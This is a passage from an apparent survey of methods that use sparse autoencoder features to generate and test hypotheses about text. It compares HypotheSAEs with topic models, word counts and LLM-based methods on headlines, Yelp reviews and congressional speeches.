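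Suppose a latent is active on 5% of texts, and its description has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85. Then $\delta = 0.15/0.95$, or about 0.16. Most of this comes from the difference between the texts on which the latent is active and the texts with the described property. At most 15% of either group lies outside their overlap. Because the target lies between 0 and 1, these mismatched texts can make the two groups' averages differ by at most 0.15. They can also make the averages of the texts outside each group differ, but they are a small share of those texts and add only $0.15 \times 0.05/0.95$, or about 0.008.

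For a latent with a separation of 0.20, the bound therefore guarantees a separation of only about 0.04 for its description. This is a weak guarantee at the separations seen in real data. The significant headline hypotheses have separations between 0.09 and 0.26 in magnitude, measured on the descriptions themselves. If latents had those separations and descriptions of the quality just assumed, the bound would guarantee 0.10 for the strongest and almost nothing for the other fourteen. For a latent with a separation of 0.10, a description could satisfy the bound and still predict the opposite outcome.

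The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which the texts where the latent and its description disagree have the most misleading targets. Ordinary errors do less harm. But precision here is measured over the whole corpus, where a rare latent's precision can be much lower than on a balanced test sample. The proposition also concerns true averages, so it does not protect against a latent that predicted the training data by luck.

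The proposition justifies the order of the steps. An analyst can screen thousands of latents by their activations, which take very little compute, and then pay for a language model only to describe the remaining latents faithfully. Movva and colleagues tested whether more faithful descriptions predict the target better, using Yelp restaurant reviews with the star rating as the target. For each of 20 latents, they generated ten descriptions and compared the most faithful with the least faithful. Median F1 was 0.79 for the most faithful descriptions and 0.53 for the least faithful. Together, the most faithful descriptions explained 76% of the variation in held-out ratings ($R^2$), and the least faithful explained 61%.

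A poor description of a latent can cause researchers to miss a predictive hypothesis. For one latent, the best description, about disputes over bills or refunds, explained 10% of the variation in ratings by itself. The worst, about a restaurant's attempt to respond to a complaint, explained 0.3%, which was not significant.

### Known answers first

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic is a topic model that clusters text embeddings. Movva and colleagues used a lasso to select among its clusters and a language model to describe the selected ones. NLParam, by Zhong and colleagues (2024), trains a small neural network to predict the target through a layer with one unit for each hypothesis the analyst wants. A language model proposes descriptions of the units, and NLParam keeps a description only if applying it to the whole dataset improves the prediction.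 HypoGeniC, by Zhou and colleagues (2024), is the closest to plain prompting. It prompts a language model with labelled examples to generate hypotheses, scores them on further examples, and uses the examples they predict incorrectly to generate new ones.

The first tests had known answers. WIKI contains 11,979 Wikipedia articles in narrow categories, such as episodes of *The Simpsons* or Atlantic tropical cyclones. The target is 1 for articles in any of the five most common categories and 0 for the rest, and a method has to work out those five categories from the target. A harder version uses 15 categories. BILLS is a similar test using the five most common topics among about 21,000 congressional bills. Movva and colleagues matched each proposed hypothesis to one true category. They calculated the F1 score between the judge's marks and the true membership, and asked GPT-4o whether the hypothesis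 and the category meant the same thing (1), something related (0.5) or something different (0). The table gives F1 first and similarity of meaning second.

| Method | WIKI, 5 categories | WIKI, 15 categories | BILLS, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.47 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.78 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.65 / 0.88 |
| NLParam | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.16 / 0.34 | 0.32 / 0.50 |
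| HypoGeniC | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.39 | 0.25 / 0.30 |

On the five-category version of WIKI, HypotheSAEs recovered the categories for *Simpsons* episodes and tropical cyclones. Its other three hypotheses were related to the right category but too broad or too narrow. For instance, it proposed New York State routes when the category covered roads throughout the north-eastern United States.

BERTopic came close on BILLS and had the better score for meaning there, which is unsurprising because topic models are designed to recover topics. Movva and colleagues also chose which activations to sample so that the descriptions on WIKI would be about as specific as its categories. An analyst looking for an unknown pattern could not do this. The target combines unrelated categories, which probably hurt the two methods driven by language models because the positive examples have very little in common.

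### Headlines, restaurants and Congress

The more useful tests used three real datasets: the headlines, the Yelp reviews, and speeches from the 2005–07 Congress, for which the target was the speaker's party. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many were significant on held-out texts and, in brackets, how well all 20 together predicted the target.

| Method | Headlines (AUC) | Yelp ($R^2$) | Congress (AUC) | Significant in total |
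|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 of 60 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 of 60 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 of 60 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 of 60 |

The methods differ much less in how well they predict the outcome than in how many significant hypotheses they find. On the Congress dataset, for example, HypotheSAEs found three times as many significant hypotheses as HypoGeniC, but its AUC was only 0.02 higher. The SAE's main advantage was a longer list of separate patterns. Many of these remained significant when Movva and colleagues controlled for the findings of earlier studies of the same headlines and speeches.

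HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs did. One of its strongest hypotheses, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", explained 67% of the variation on its own, but a restaurant owner would learn from it only that disappointed customers give low ratings. HypotheSAEs produced more specific reasons, such as food poisoning, dishonest business practices and aggressive staff.

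But its Yelp list is also repetitive. Six of its 15 significant hypotheses are complaints about staff or service, and three of those are about rudeness or staff attitudes in slightly different words. With 10,000 held-out reviews, a regression can detect small differences between hypotheses that mean nearly the same thing, so the number of significant hypotheses overstates the number of different ideas.

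A hypothesis can be statistically significant but useless, so Movva and colleagues asked three computational social scientists from outside the project to rate the significant hypotheses about headlines and Congress. By majority vote, 24 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs were helpful for understanding the target, 29 were clear enough to apply to new texts, and 23 were both. BERTopic, the next best method, had seven that were both, out of only 11 significant hypotheses. HypotheSAEs therefore led mostly because it produced more significant hypotheses, though its pass rate was also higher (77% against 64%).

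### What the SAE itself adds

HypotheSAEs differs from the other methods in several ways, including how it selects features and writes descriptions. To isolate the effect of the SAE, Movva and colleagues replaced its latents with other features and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They tried the raw embedding dimensions, the first 256 principal components, and the 20 units of a small neural network trained to predict the target.

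| Features described | Significant hypotheses | Mean predictiveness | Mean fidelity (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 45 of 60 | 0.717 | 0.836 |
| Embedding dimensions | 30 of 60 | 0.706 | 0.545 |
| Units of a predictive network | 27 of 60 | 0.699 | 0.640 |
| Principal components | 23 of 60 | 0.697 | 0.547 |

The SAE produced 15 more significant hypotheses than the best alternative, the embedding dimensions. Its mean fidelity was 0.84, while the best score among the alternatives was 0.64. A judge answering at random on this balanced test would score about 0.5, so the descriptions of the embedding dimensions were little better than guesses about what those dimensions encode.

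The poor descriptions of embedding dimensions still produced 30 significant hypotheses, more than NLParam, BERTopic or HypoGeniC. A description can fail to match its dimension and still name a property that happens to predict the target. Predictiveness, an average of AUC and $R^2$ over the datasets, was also nearly the same without the SAE. These results suggest that part of HypotheSAEs' advantage comes from selecting features on the full dataset and describing them from well-chosen examples, which doesn't require an SAE. The SAE made the hypotheses more specific and less repetitive.

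Movva and colleagues also measured how much predictive information is lost at each step from embeddings to hypotheses, and the largest loss came at a different step in each dataset. On headlines, it came between the embeddings and the full set of latents, where AUC fell by 0.08. A larger SAE did not help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it. On Yelp, the main loss came from replacing activations with descriptions, which lowered $R^2$ by 0.06. On Congress, the only loss came from cutting 4,096 latents down to 20. An analyst could use the same check to decide whether to collect more texts, ask for more hypotheses or improve the descriptions.

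### Cost

HypotheSAEs generated 20 hypotheses about Congress in 18 minutes for $1.29. HypoGeniC took nearly ten hours and cost $11.02, and NLParam took fifteen hours and cost $69.92, although both used only 20,000 speech excerpts, compared with 114,000 for HypotheSAEs. The two slower methods use a language model to apply candidate hypotheses to all their training texts, so their cost grows with the dataset. Movva and colleagues estimate that either method would cost more than $500 on all 200,000 Yelp reviews.

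BERTopic cost even less, at $0.19, and took three minutes. HypotheSAEs can match that price if the analyst accepts the first description of each latent without checking its fidelity. On Congress, skipping the check brought the cost to $0.15 and produced 14 significant hypotheses, compared with 15 with the check. The AUC was 0.70 in both cases. Choosing the best of three descriptions therefore helped little on Congress, despite the large gap between the best and worst of ten on Yelp.

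These January 2025 prices cover proposing the hypotheses but not testing them on held-out excerpts, which is what makes them credible. Checking fidelity on the Congress dataset takes 12,000 judgements (20 latents, three descriptions each, 200 texts per description). Applying 20 hypotheses to all 12,000 held-out excerpts takes 240,000 judgements, which would cost more than $20 at the same price per judgement. Every method needs this test. An analyst can save money by testing on a smaller sample, but may miss weak effects.

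### Do the 2024 comparisons still hold?

Movva and colleagues ran their comparisons on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. They were generous to the competing methods in some ways, allowing them up to 50 times HypotheSAEs' cost and many more training texts than the methods' inventors had used. But HypoGeniC wrote its hypotheses with its default model, GPT-4o-mini, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to write its descriptions. Even in 2024, a better model for HypoGeniC might have narrowed the gap.

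Xu, Liu and Ai tested newer models in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. They built pairs of text collections with known differences from summaries of bills. In one test, the two collections covered the same six topics but different subtopics. For example, the health bills might concern mental health in one collection and the drug industry in the other. Each method could propose three hypotheses, and only the differences in three social-policy topics counted. GPT-4.1, which read 100 texts from each collection, reached an F1 of 0.33, and the lasso over SAE latents reached 0.39. When Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 the topic of each bill, its F1 rose to 0.41, but its hypotheses were less similar to the true differences than the SAE's were (0.33 against 0.56 on the similarity scale).

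Xu and colleagues then varied the number of texts and switched to a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4. Neither change consistently improved the results. This is good evidence that a better model is not enough to fix the simplest kind of prompting, in which the model reads a sample once and lists the patterns it finds. But a language model can also run its own statistical tests and revise its hypotheses, which Xu and colleagues did not try in this test.

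Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, introduced a method of that kind, called ExperiGen. One language model proposes a hypothesis. A second decides how to measure it, labels the texts, writes and runs the statistical analysis, and reports the results. The first model then revises the hypothesis. They compared ExperiGen with HypotheSAEs, HypoGeniC and a plain request to classify the texts. The three hypothesis methods all used the open model Qwen3-32B to generate hypotheses. The table shows the percentage of new texts that GPT-4o classified correctly using each method's results.

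| Task | HypotheSAEs | HypoGeniC | Plain request | ExperiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | 62.9 | 76.0 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| Headline clicks | 61.9 | 63.2 | 68.2 | 70.0 |
| Signs of mental stress | 60.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 74.0 |
| AI-written text | 76.9 | 87.0 | 79.0 | 88.8 |
| Persuasive arguments | 87.1 | 93.0 | 83.2 | 94.0 |
| Party in Congress | 73.9 | 72.6 | 73.7 | 79.4 |

HypotheSAEs did worse than HypoGeniC on the first five tasks, reversing the original result. These tasks have fewer than 1,000 examples each, which is very little data for training an SAE. On Congress, which has 40,000 training examples, HypotheSAEs did slightly better than HypoGeniC but much worse than ExperiGen.

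Accuracy is a doubtful measure of discovery, though. GPT-4o could identify a speaker's party from the text about as well without hypotheses as with those from HypotheSAEs, so a high score may depend heavily on what the model already knows. Both this comparison and the original one also come from the inventors of whichever method won. Still, an approach that barely existed when Movva and colleagues chose their baselines now beats HypotheSAEs on a large dataset, the kind that suits HypotheSAEs best, so the 2024 baselines no longer represent what language models can do.

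ExperiGen can also capture patterns that an SAE applied to single texts can't. In a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, it found that early replies to a post succeeded 19.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for later ones. Whether a reply is early depends on when the other replies were posted, so no latent computed from the reply's own words could represent it.

Researchers are still developing benchmarks that could settle such comparisons. The first five tasks in the table come from HypoBench, which has 194 datasets according to *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026). That paper argues that existing benchmarks of this kind lack a fully specified mechanism behind the data, and it offers a new benchmark built around such mechanisms. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) also plants known patterns, but in tables of data rather than text. In one method it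 tests, a statistical model ranks the columns by how well they predict the outcome and a language model turns the ranking into hypotheses, which is the same division of labour as in HypotheSAEs.

### Choosing which differences count

The held-out test shows that a pattern extends to new texts from the same source, but it may still be uninteresting. Among the hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, the strongest marker of Republican speeches was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", with a separation of 0.30. Sengupta and colleagues found that the phrase is typical of whichever party holds the majority, and 95% of the speeches in their data came from sessions with a Republican majority. Once they controlled for the session, the phrase no longer predicted party.

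Xu and colleagues adapted HypotheSAEs to account for such background variables, or covariates, by changing only the regression step. Their first method puts texts into groups, such as bills on the same topic, and subtracts the group's average from each activation and from the target. This removes differences between groups and leaves those within them. The method also gives more weight to texts from small groups so that large groups don't dominate the results.

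In the test on bills, the adapted lasso raised F1 from 0.39 to 0.53. The benefit grew when Xu and colleagues made the social-policy topics scarce in one of the collections. The ordinary lasso's F1 then fell to 0.23, no better than a control in which GPT-4.1 described the difference between two small random samples of texts, while the adapted version stayed at 0.53. The ordinary lasso's three hypotheses covered larger differences outside social policy, because it had no information that social policy was the topic of interest.

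Subtracting averages does not help when a relationship changes direction between groups. If a subtopic indicates the first collection before 2011 and the second collection afterwards, the two effects cancel over the whole period, and the ordinary lasso does not detect the relationship. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second set of columns to the regression, containing each activation multiplied by the covariate, so that a latent can have one coefficient before 2011 and another after. This raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.58. However, it makes the regression much larger, with many nearly empty columns, and this version did worse than the ordinary lasso on the first test.

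Xu and colleagues also ran the ordinary lasso on the speeches from Congress, using GPT-4.1 to write the descriptions. The ten resulting hypotheses repeated much of the original list, including requests for unanimous consent, the scheduling of Senate votes, the national debt, and criticism of Republicans and of tax cuts for the rich. A different group using a different language model therefore reached similar findings, though with the same code and speeches. Adding a covariate for whether a speech discussed policy or procedure changed only two of the ten hypotheses. The one about requests for unanimous consent remained because the covariate does not record which party has the majority.

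For the speeches and a set of mathematics lessons, experts rated the usefulness of the hypotheses that one version found and the other missed. Those from the adapted version averaged 3.10 out of 5 and those from the ordinary lasso averaged 2.50, but each average covers just five hypotheses.

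## What do SAE features add to word counts, dictionaries and topic models in social science?

Social scientists looked for partisan language in Congress long before they could ask a language model to describe it. They mostly counted words, singly or in groups, and many still do. Movva and colleagues argue that these methods leave the hardest step to the researcher, because they output lists of words or documents that someone who knows the subject has to interpret. To compare the methods, take an invented sentence from a speech:

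> Oil companies are making record profits while families in my state cannot afford to fill their tanks.

### One sentence, six methods

The simplest method counts how often each party uses a word or a short phrase (an n-gram). Raw counts mislead in two ways. Differences in frequency favour common words such as "the", while ratios favour phrases that one party happened to use three times and the other once. In "Fightin' Words" (2009), Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn dealt with this by dividing the logarithm of the ratio by its standard error. If Democrats use a phrase $y_D$ times, which is a share $f_D$ of all their phrases, and Republicans use it $y_R$ times, a share $f_R$, the score is roughly

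$$z \approx \frac{\log (f_D / f_R)}{\sqrt{1/y_D + 1/y_R}}$$

The full method also adds some imaginary occurrences of each phrase to both parties' counts, which pulls the scores of rare phrases further towards zero. Suppose each party's speeches contain a million phrases, and "oil companies" occurs 300 times among the Democrats' and 100 times among the Republicans'. The score is 1.10/0.115, or about 9.5. A phrase with three occurrences against one has the same ratio but a score of only 0.95, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In this method, the invented sentence only adds one more use of a Democratic phrase.

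In social science, a dictionary is a list of words that researchers have assigned to a category, such as negative emotion. A text's score is the share of its words that are on the list. If a 17-word complaint about oil companies' profits has one word on the positive list ("profits") and none on the negative list, it scores 6% positive and 0% negative. Such errors may average out over thousands of texts, but not if they are related to the outcome being studied. For example, politicians who attack the oil industry probably mention profits more than others do.

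Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in 2003, learns its groups of words from the texts. It is the classic topic model. A topic $k$ is a set of probabilities $\beta_{k,w}$, one for each word $w$ in the vocabulary, and a document has a share $\theta_k$ of each topic. The model assumes that every word came about in two steps, first a random draw of a topic according to the document's shares, then a random draw of a word from that topic. The probability of a word in the document is therefore

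$$P(w) = \sum_k \theta_k\, \beta_{k,w}$$

Fitting the model finds topics and shares that make the actual words probable. The model might assign the invented sentence 60% to a topic whose top words are "oil, gas, energy, prices" and 40% to one whose top words are "families, income, afford, pay". The researcher chooses the number of topics beforehand and names them afterwards. The shares must sum to one, so the energy share falls if the speaker goes on to discuss schools, even though she has said no less about energy.

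The structural topic model, which Roberts and colleagues introduced in 2014, adds a regression to this design, so that a topic's expected share of a document can depend on covariates such as the speaker's party or the date. A typical result would be that Democrats devote three percentage points more of their speeches to the energy topic than Republicans do, with an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the estimated shares.

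Word counts, dictionaries and topic models take little account of word order. "Oil companies are making record profits while families in my state cannot afford to fill their tanks" has exactly the same words as "Families in my state are making record profits while oil companies cannot afford to fill their tanks", so both sentences get the same dictionary score and topic shares. Counting the phrase "oil companies" would not distinguish them either, because it appears in both.

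BERTopic starts from dense embeddings, which do depend on word order. It compresses them to a few dimensions, looks for dense clusters, and treats each cluster as a topic. A document belongs to one cluster or to none. To show what a cluster is about, BERTopic picks out words that are frequent in it and rare elsewhere, using the weight

$$\text{count in cluster} \times \log\left(1 + \frac{\text{average words per cluster}}{\text{count in all clusters}}\right)$$

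If clusters average 20,000 words and 200 of the 400 occurrences of "oil" are in the energy cluster, "oil" gets a weight of 786 there. "The" occurs 1,000 times in that cluster but gets a weight of only 182, because it occurs 100,000 times in total. The invented sentence would join the energy cluster, and the result would not show the remark about family budgets separately.

An SAE can represent both parts of the sentence and the speaker's attitude. In Movva and colleagues' SAE for Congress, one latent represents price-gouging or the energy market, judging by the examples that Peng and colleagues list, and another led to the hypothesis "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". The invented sentence would probably activate both. A latent can also respond to a subject that the text doesn't name. For example, Peng and colleagues show that the headline "Why are People In Mexico Taking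 To The Streets?" activates a latent for protests, though no single word in it means protest. Activations don't have to sum to one, but TopK limits how many latents can be active, so a minor subject in a long text can still be left out.

| Method | Unit of meaning | Must shares sum to one? | Context | Covariates and uncertainty | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts | Word or phrase | No | Only within the phrase | Standard error per phrase; covariates need a separate regression | Working out why a phrase is partisan |
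| Dictionary | List of words | No | None | Added in a later regression | Building and validating the list |
| LDA | Probabilities over words | Yes | Which words share a document | Uncertainty about shares; no covariates | Choosing the number of topics, naming them |
| Structural topic model | Probabilities over words | Yes | Which words share a document | Both are part of the model | As for LDA, plus choosing covariates |
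| BERTopic | Cluster of documents | One topic at most | Whole text | Added in a later regression | Choosing settings, naming clusters |
| SAE | Latent with a description | No | Whole text, or the text before each token | Added in the regression that selects latents | Choosing the size, checking descriptions |

Background variables can distort the results of any of these methods. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party because some states have far more public land than others.

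### Does the SAE find anything that earlier studies missed?

Movva and colleagues tested this on congressional speeches and Upworthy headlines, which other researchers had already studied closely. For Congress, they took 150 Republican and 150 Democratic phrases of two or three words from a study by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, and counted them in each speech excerpt. A regression on these counts predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. They then had HypotheSAEs produce 100 hypotheses instead of the usual 20. Of these, 33 were significant, and adding them to the regression raised the AUC to 0.74. 28 of the 33 remained significant when the regression also included the phrase counts.

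The phrase "oil companies" is on the Democratic list, but the list doesn't show whether Democrats defended the companies or attacked them. The matching hypothesis specifies that the speaker criticizes them. Another hypothesis, that the speaker criticizes how the government allocates resources, contrasting needs at home with actions abroad, has no obvious matching phrase. Clustering also captures some attitudes. One of BERTopic's ten significant hypotheses about Congress concerned criticism of the Republican leadership, but most of the others named subjects, such as Darfur or immigration. Four of the 15 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs's main run described criticism.

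However, the rise from 0.61 to 0.74 overstates what the new concepts contribute, because the test also changed how concepts were measured. An excerpt has at most ten sentences, so most of the 300 phrases will be absent from it, whereas an LLM judge can recognise a criticism of oil companies in any wording. A hypothesis might still be predictive after controlling for the phrases only because the judge measures the same idea more accurately. A fairer test would have the judge mark the ideas behind the phrases as well. Word counts can also do better than 300 published phrases, and a classifier that uses the whole vocabulary would be a stronger baseline.

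The headline test doesn't have this flaw. Batista and Ross had used a language model to generate hypotheses about the same headlines for marketing researchers, and validated five of them with human annotators. Movva and colleagues had their LLM judge mark the headlines for these five hypotheses and their own 15 significant ones. The five predicted the winning headline with an AUC of 0.59, and the combined set of 20 reached 0.70. All 15 remained significant after controlling for the five. The earlier hypotheses seem to have added very little, since HypotheSAEs's own list of 20 had already reached 0.69. However, five hypotheses can't cover as much ground as 15.

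Robertson and colleagues (2023) had applied dictionaries to these headlines and found that negative words increase clicks and positive words reduce them. The SAE hypotheses agree and are more specific. Headlines about situations that cause discomfort or embarrassment won 16 percentage points more often than others, and those about responses to offensive behaviour won 9 points more often. Headlines about initiatives that help a community won 16 points less often. But headlines about environmental problems also won 15 points less often, though many of them presumably contain negative words. A single negativity score would average these with the headlines about embarrassing situations, so an editor who relied on it would wrongly expect headlines about environmental problems to do well.

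Similarly, Banerjee and Urminsky (2024) found that words from a dictionary of emotional intensity attract clicks, whereas the SAE hypothesis concerns surprise in particular, which a writer can act on more easily. The SAE was not essential to this finding, though, since NLParam, which has no SAE, also produced a significant hypothesis about surprise.

### Topic models made from latents

A latent and a topic have much in common. Each is a recurring pattern that the method learns without supervision, and each has a strength in every document. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, show that under certain assumptions the resemblance is exact. They change LDA so that it generates an embedding instead of words. Each document still has topic shares $\theta$, but each draw now adds a small vector to the embedding, pointing in the direction of the chosen topic. When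 the draws become very numerous and very small, the embedding $D$ becomes

$$D = Wa + \text{noise}, \qquad a = s\,\theta$$

where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions and $s$ is the overall strength of the document's topics. The next step is to ask which $a$ is most probable given the embedding. If large values of $s$ are exponentially less likely and all mixtures of topics are equally likely beforehand, the answer is the $a \ge 0$ that minimises

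$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - Wa \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert a \rVert_1$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\beta$ sets how quickly the probability of $s$ falls. Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the standard SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. The activations are therefore topic shares multiplied by a strength, and dividing them by their sum recovers the shares. Girrbach and Akata derive a similar result for TopK and BatchTopK.

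The derivation assumes that topics occur independently, which is rarely true of political speech. It also doesn't show that the directions are themes in the ordinary sense. As Girrbach and Akata acknowledge, embeddings also encode sentiment, style and document length, and an SAE may learn latents for those. Such latents are a nuisance to someone who only wants to list a corpus's topics, but useful to someone studying how politicians talk about oil.

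To compare SAEs with existing topic models, researchers estimated which words go with each SAE latent, then clustered the latents into topics. An analyst can change the number of topics without retraining the SAE. The researchers tested this method against eight neural topic models on five text collections, including news, film reviews and tweets. In one test of coherence, an LLM judge had to pick out a word from another topic that was mixed in with five of a topic's top words. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time. With 50 topics, the judge succeeded on 54% of trials for the SAE and 45% for the best competitor. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. One competitor had more varied topics than the SAE.

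These gains are clear, but the eight comparison models do not include ordinary LDA or the structural topic model, the two that social scientists are most likely to have used. Girrbach and Akata left out BERTopic because it gives each document at most one topic.

In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), including LDA co-inventor David Blei, compared their method with LDA. They keep the topic model but replace its words with SAE latents. They run each document through the reader model Gemma 2 9B and count, for each of about 16,000 latents, the tokens on which its activation is above the 80th percentile of its nonzero values. A language model removes latents for grammar and other irrelevant features, and LDA then treats the remaining counts as word counts. Each resulting topic is a weighted list of latent descriptions. Zheng and colleagues adapted BERTopic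 and a third model in the same way.

Coherence scores don't measure whether a topic fits its documents, so Zheng and colleagues also showed GPT-4.1 a document with the topics that two models had assigned to it and asked which set captured it better. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of comparisons. The table gives the ratings for LDA on five of their eight datasets. The first number in each cell is for raw lists of words or descriptions, and the second is for one-sentence summaries of those lists.

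| Texts | LDA on words | LDA on latents |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of congressional bills | 1763 / 1578 | 1571 / 1638 |
| Wikipedia articles | 1575 / 1551 | 1641 / 1628 |
| Short emotional Reddit comments | 1442 / 1452 | 1728 / 1630 |
| Poems | 1573 / 1522 | 1662 / 1536 |
| Short stories | 1545 / 1439 | 1813 / 1674 |

The latent versions of the three adapted models beat their word versions in 42 of 48 comparisons across all the datasets. A study with 68 people on the Wikipedia articles and the poems produced rankings close to GPT-4.1's.

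Bills were the exception, which matters for political science. Word-based LDA led by 192 points on them when the judge saw the raw lists, enough to win three times out of four. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions being less specific than the keywords. Bills also have distinctive vocabularies, so counting words already finds most of their subjects. More than 70% of the latent-based topics on bills correlated closely with a word-based topic across documents, compared with almost none on the Reddit comments and the poems.

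Both versions found the religious theme in a poem by Phillis Wheatley on being brought from Africa to America, but only the latent version also assigned one topic about race and cultural identity and another about historical and civic matters. The case for latents is therefore strongest when writers express a theme without a fixed vocabulary, or when texts are too short for words to recur.

### Studies that put the features to use

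Roberts and colleagues proposed the structural topic model for analyzing answers to open-ended survey questions, and economists now have an SAE method for the same task. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Jacob Carlson considers an experiment in which some participants receive a piece of information and everyone then writes a reaction. A ready-made SAE converts each answer into about 10,000 yes-or-no entries, one per latent. The economist compares how often each latent is active in the treated and control groups, and tests all the differences together.

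With 10,000 tests, the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.000005, which a few hundred answers will seldom produce. Carlson relaxes this standard and accounts for correlations between latents. An economist can choose a number $k$ and limit the chance of $k$ or more false findings, rather than limiting the chance of any to 5%. Carlson proves that an existing procedure for this remains valid in large samples even when latents far outnumber participants. He applied the method to the texts of three published economics studies and reports that it reproduced some of their findings, refined others and added new ones. Each analysis took about an hour on a rented graphics processor.

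The guarantee covers latents, not their descriptions. Carlson tests each description separately, on held-out answers, by measuring how often an LLM judge agrees with the latent. This measure can make a bad description of a rare latent look accurate. If the latent is active on 2% of answers and the judge never finds the description in any of them, the judge still agrees with the latent on 98% of answers.

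In education, Xu and colleagues looked for what distinguishes mathematics lessons in which teachers deal well with pupils' errors. The ordinary lasso produced hypotheses about classroom management, such as telling pupils to collect items and enforcing compliance. When they controlled for how much of a lesson was spent managing behaviour, the hypotheses were closer to teaching, such as putting pupils in small groups and prompting them to explain concepts to one another. The experts also preferred the adapted version for the lessons alone (an average of 3.00 against 2.33), though each average covers only three hypotheses.

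Other studies follow themes over time. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) applies an SAE to embeddings of posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and averages each feature's activation over each day's posts. This gives a daily series for every learned feature, whereas a dictionary gives one only for the themes its compilers thought of. Girrbach and Akata had a model caption 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints and applied their SAE to the captions. Domestic scenes were most common between 1780 and 1804 and then declined steadily, while landscapes and buildings became much more common in the twentieth century. Any consistent bias in the captions, such as leaving out small figures in a landscape, would carry over into these trends.

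*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses latents as possible causes, with text as the treatment rather than the response. It finds latents that represent a given concept by selecting those whose activations differ most between texts with and without the concept, then fitting lasso regressions on between 16 and 256 of them. Because lasso coefficients depend on how many latents are in the regression, it orders the latents by their median rank across the fits. Unlike most of the work described here, this method starts from a concept the researcher has already named.

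### Where the older methods are still better

Anyone can check a phrase count by searching for the phrase, and the count will be the same in ten years. An SAE hypothesis is harder to check because an error in the embedding model, the latent, the description or the judge can produce the same wrong number. HypotheSAEs, as Movva and colleagues ran it, may also be hard to repeat later, because it depends on commercial models for the embeddings, the descriptions and the judging, and their owner can withdraw them. Carlson's approach is easier to repeat because it can use an open reader model and a published SAE.

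Dictionaries also make studies comparable. Two teams that apply the same list to different newspapers measure the same thing, and earlier researchers may already have checked the list against human readers. Researchers still have to do this check for a concept from a new SAE hypothesis before they can use it as a measure.

Topic models still have an advantage in statistical theory. The intervals of a structural topic model account for uncertainty in a document's estimated topic shares, whereas the final regression in HypotheSAEs treats the judge's marks as exact, so its p-values don't account for the judge's mistakes. Computing requirements matter less than they did, although Zheng and colleagues' method needs a graphics processor large enough for the reader model, while LDA on words runs on a laptop.

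Sometimes the choice of words is the finding. In the 2005–07 Congress, Republicans spoke of the "death tax" and Democrats of the "estate tax", though both meant the same tax. Phrase counts detect this difference, but an SAE that has learned a single latent for taxes on inheritance would miss it.

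## How can SAE features explain the difference between two bodies of text?

Comparing the speeches of two parties is an example of dataset diffing, which means finding properties that are more frequent in one body of text than in another. An analyst might also compare this year's complaints with last year's, or human writing with machine writing. HypotheSAEs can do this if the target variable is the corpus each text came from. Jiang and colleagues use a simpler procedure that doesn't require regression or training a new SAE.

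### Counting latents in two corpora

They run every document through the reader model and mark a latent as present if it activates on at least one token. For each latent, they calculate the share of documents that have it in each corpus, then subtract one share from the other. Here is an invented comparison of reviews for two branches of a restaurant chain:

| Latent's description | Airport branch | City branch | Difference (points) |
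|---|---|---|---|
| Travel and departures | 30% | 2% | +28 |
| Waiting for a table or food | 42% | 15% | +27 |
| Praise for the staff | 35% | 36% | −1 |
| Full stop at the end of a sentence | 98% | 98% | 0 |

The procedure keeps up to 200 latents whose frequencies differ by more than three percentage points. In this example, it keeps the first two. A language model then writes a new description of each, because the ready-made descriptions came from chatbot conversations and may not fit other texts. In the airport reviews, for instance, the travel latent might respond mainly to customers who had to leave by a set time.

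Many latents respond to nearly the same thing, so a language model condenses the list into at most ten distinct hypotheses. An LLM judge then checks every document against each hypothesis, and the result is the difference between the two sets in how often the hypothesis holds. Jiang and colleagues count a hypothesis as valid if this difference exceeds one percentage point, which is a low threshold because a gap of that size between two sets of 1,000 documents can easily arise by chance.

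With more than two corpora, they take a feature's frequency in one corpus and subtract its highest frequency in any of the others. Suppose the chain also has a motorway branch, where 40% of reviews mention waiting and 5% mention travel. The airport's score for waiting falls from 27 to 2, below the threshold, while its score for travel stays at 25. The analyst learns what is unique to the airport branch, but not that customers wait a long time at both the airport and the motorway.

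### Recovering known differences

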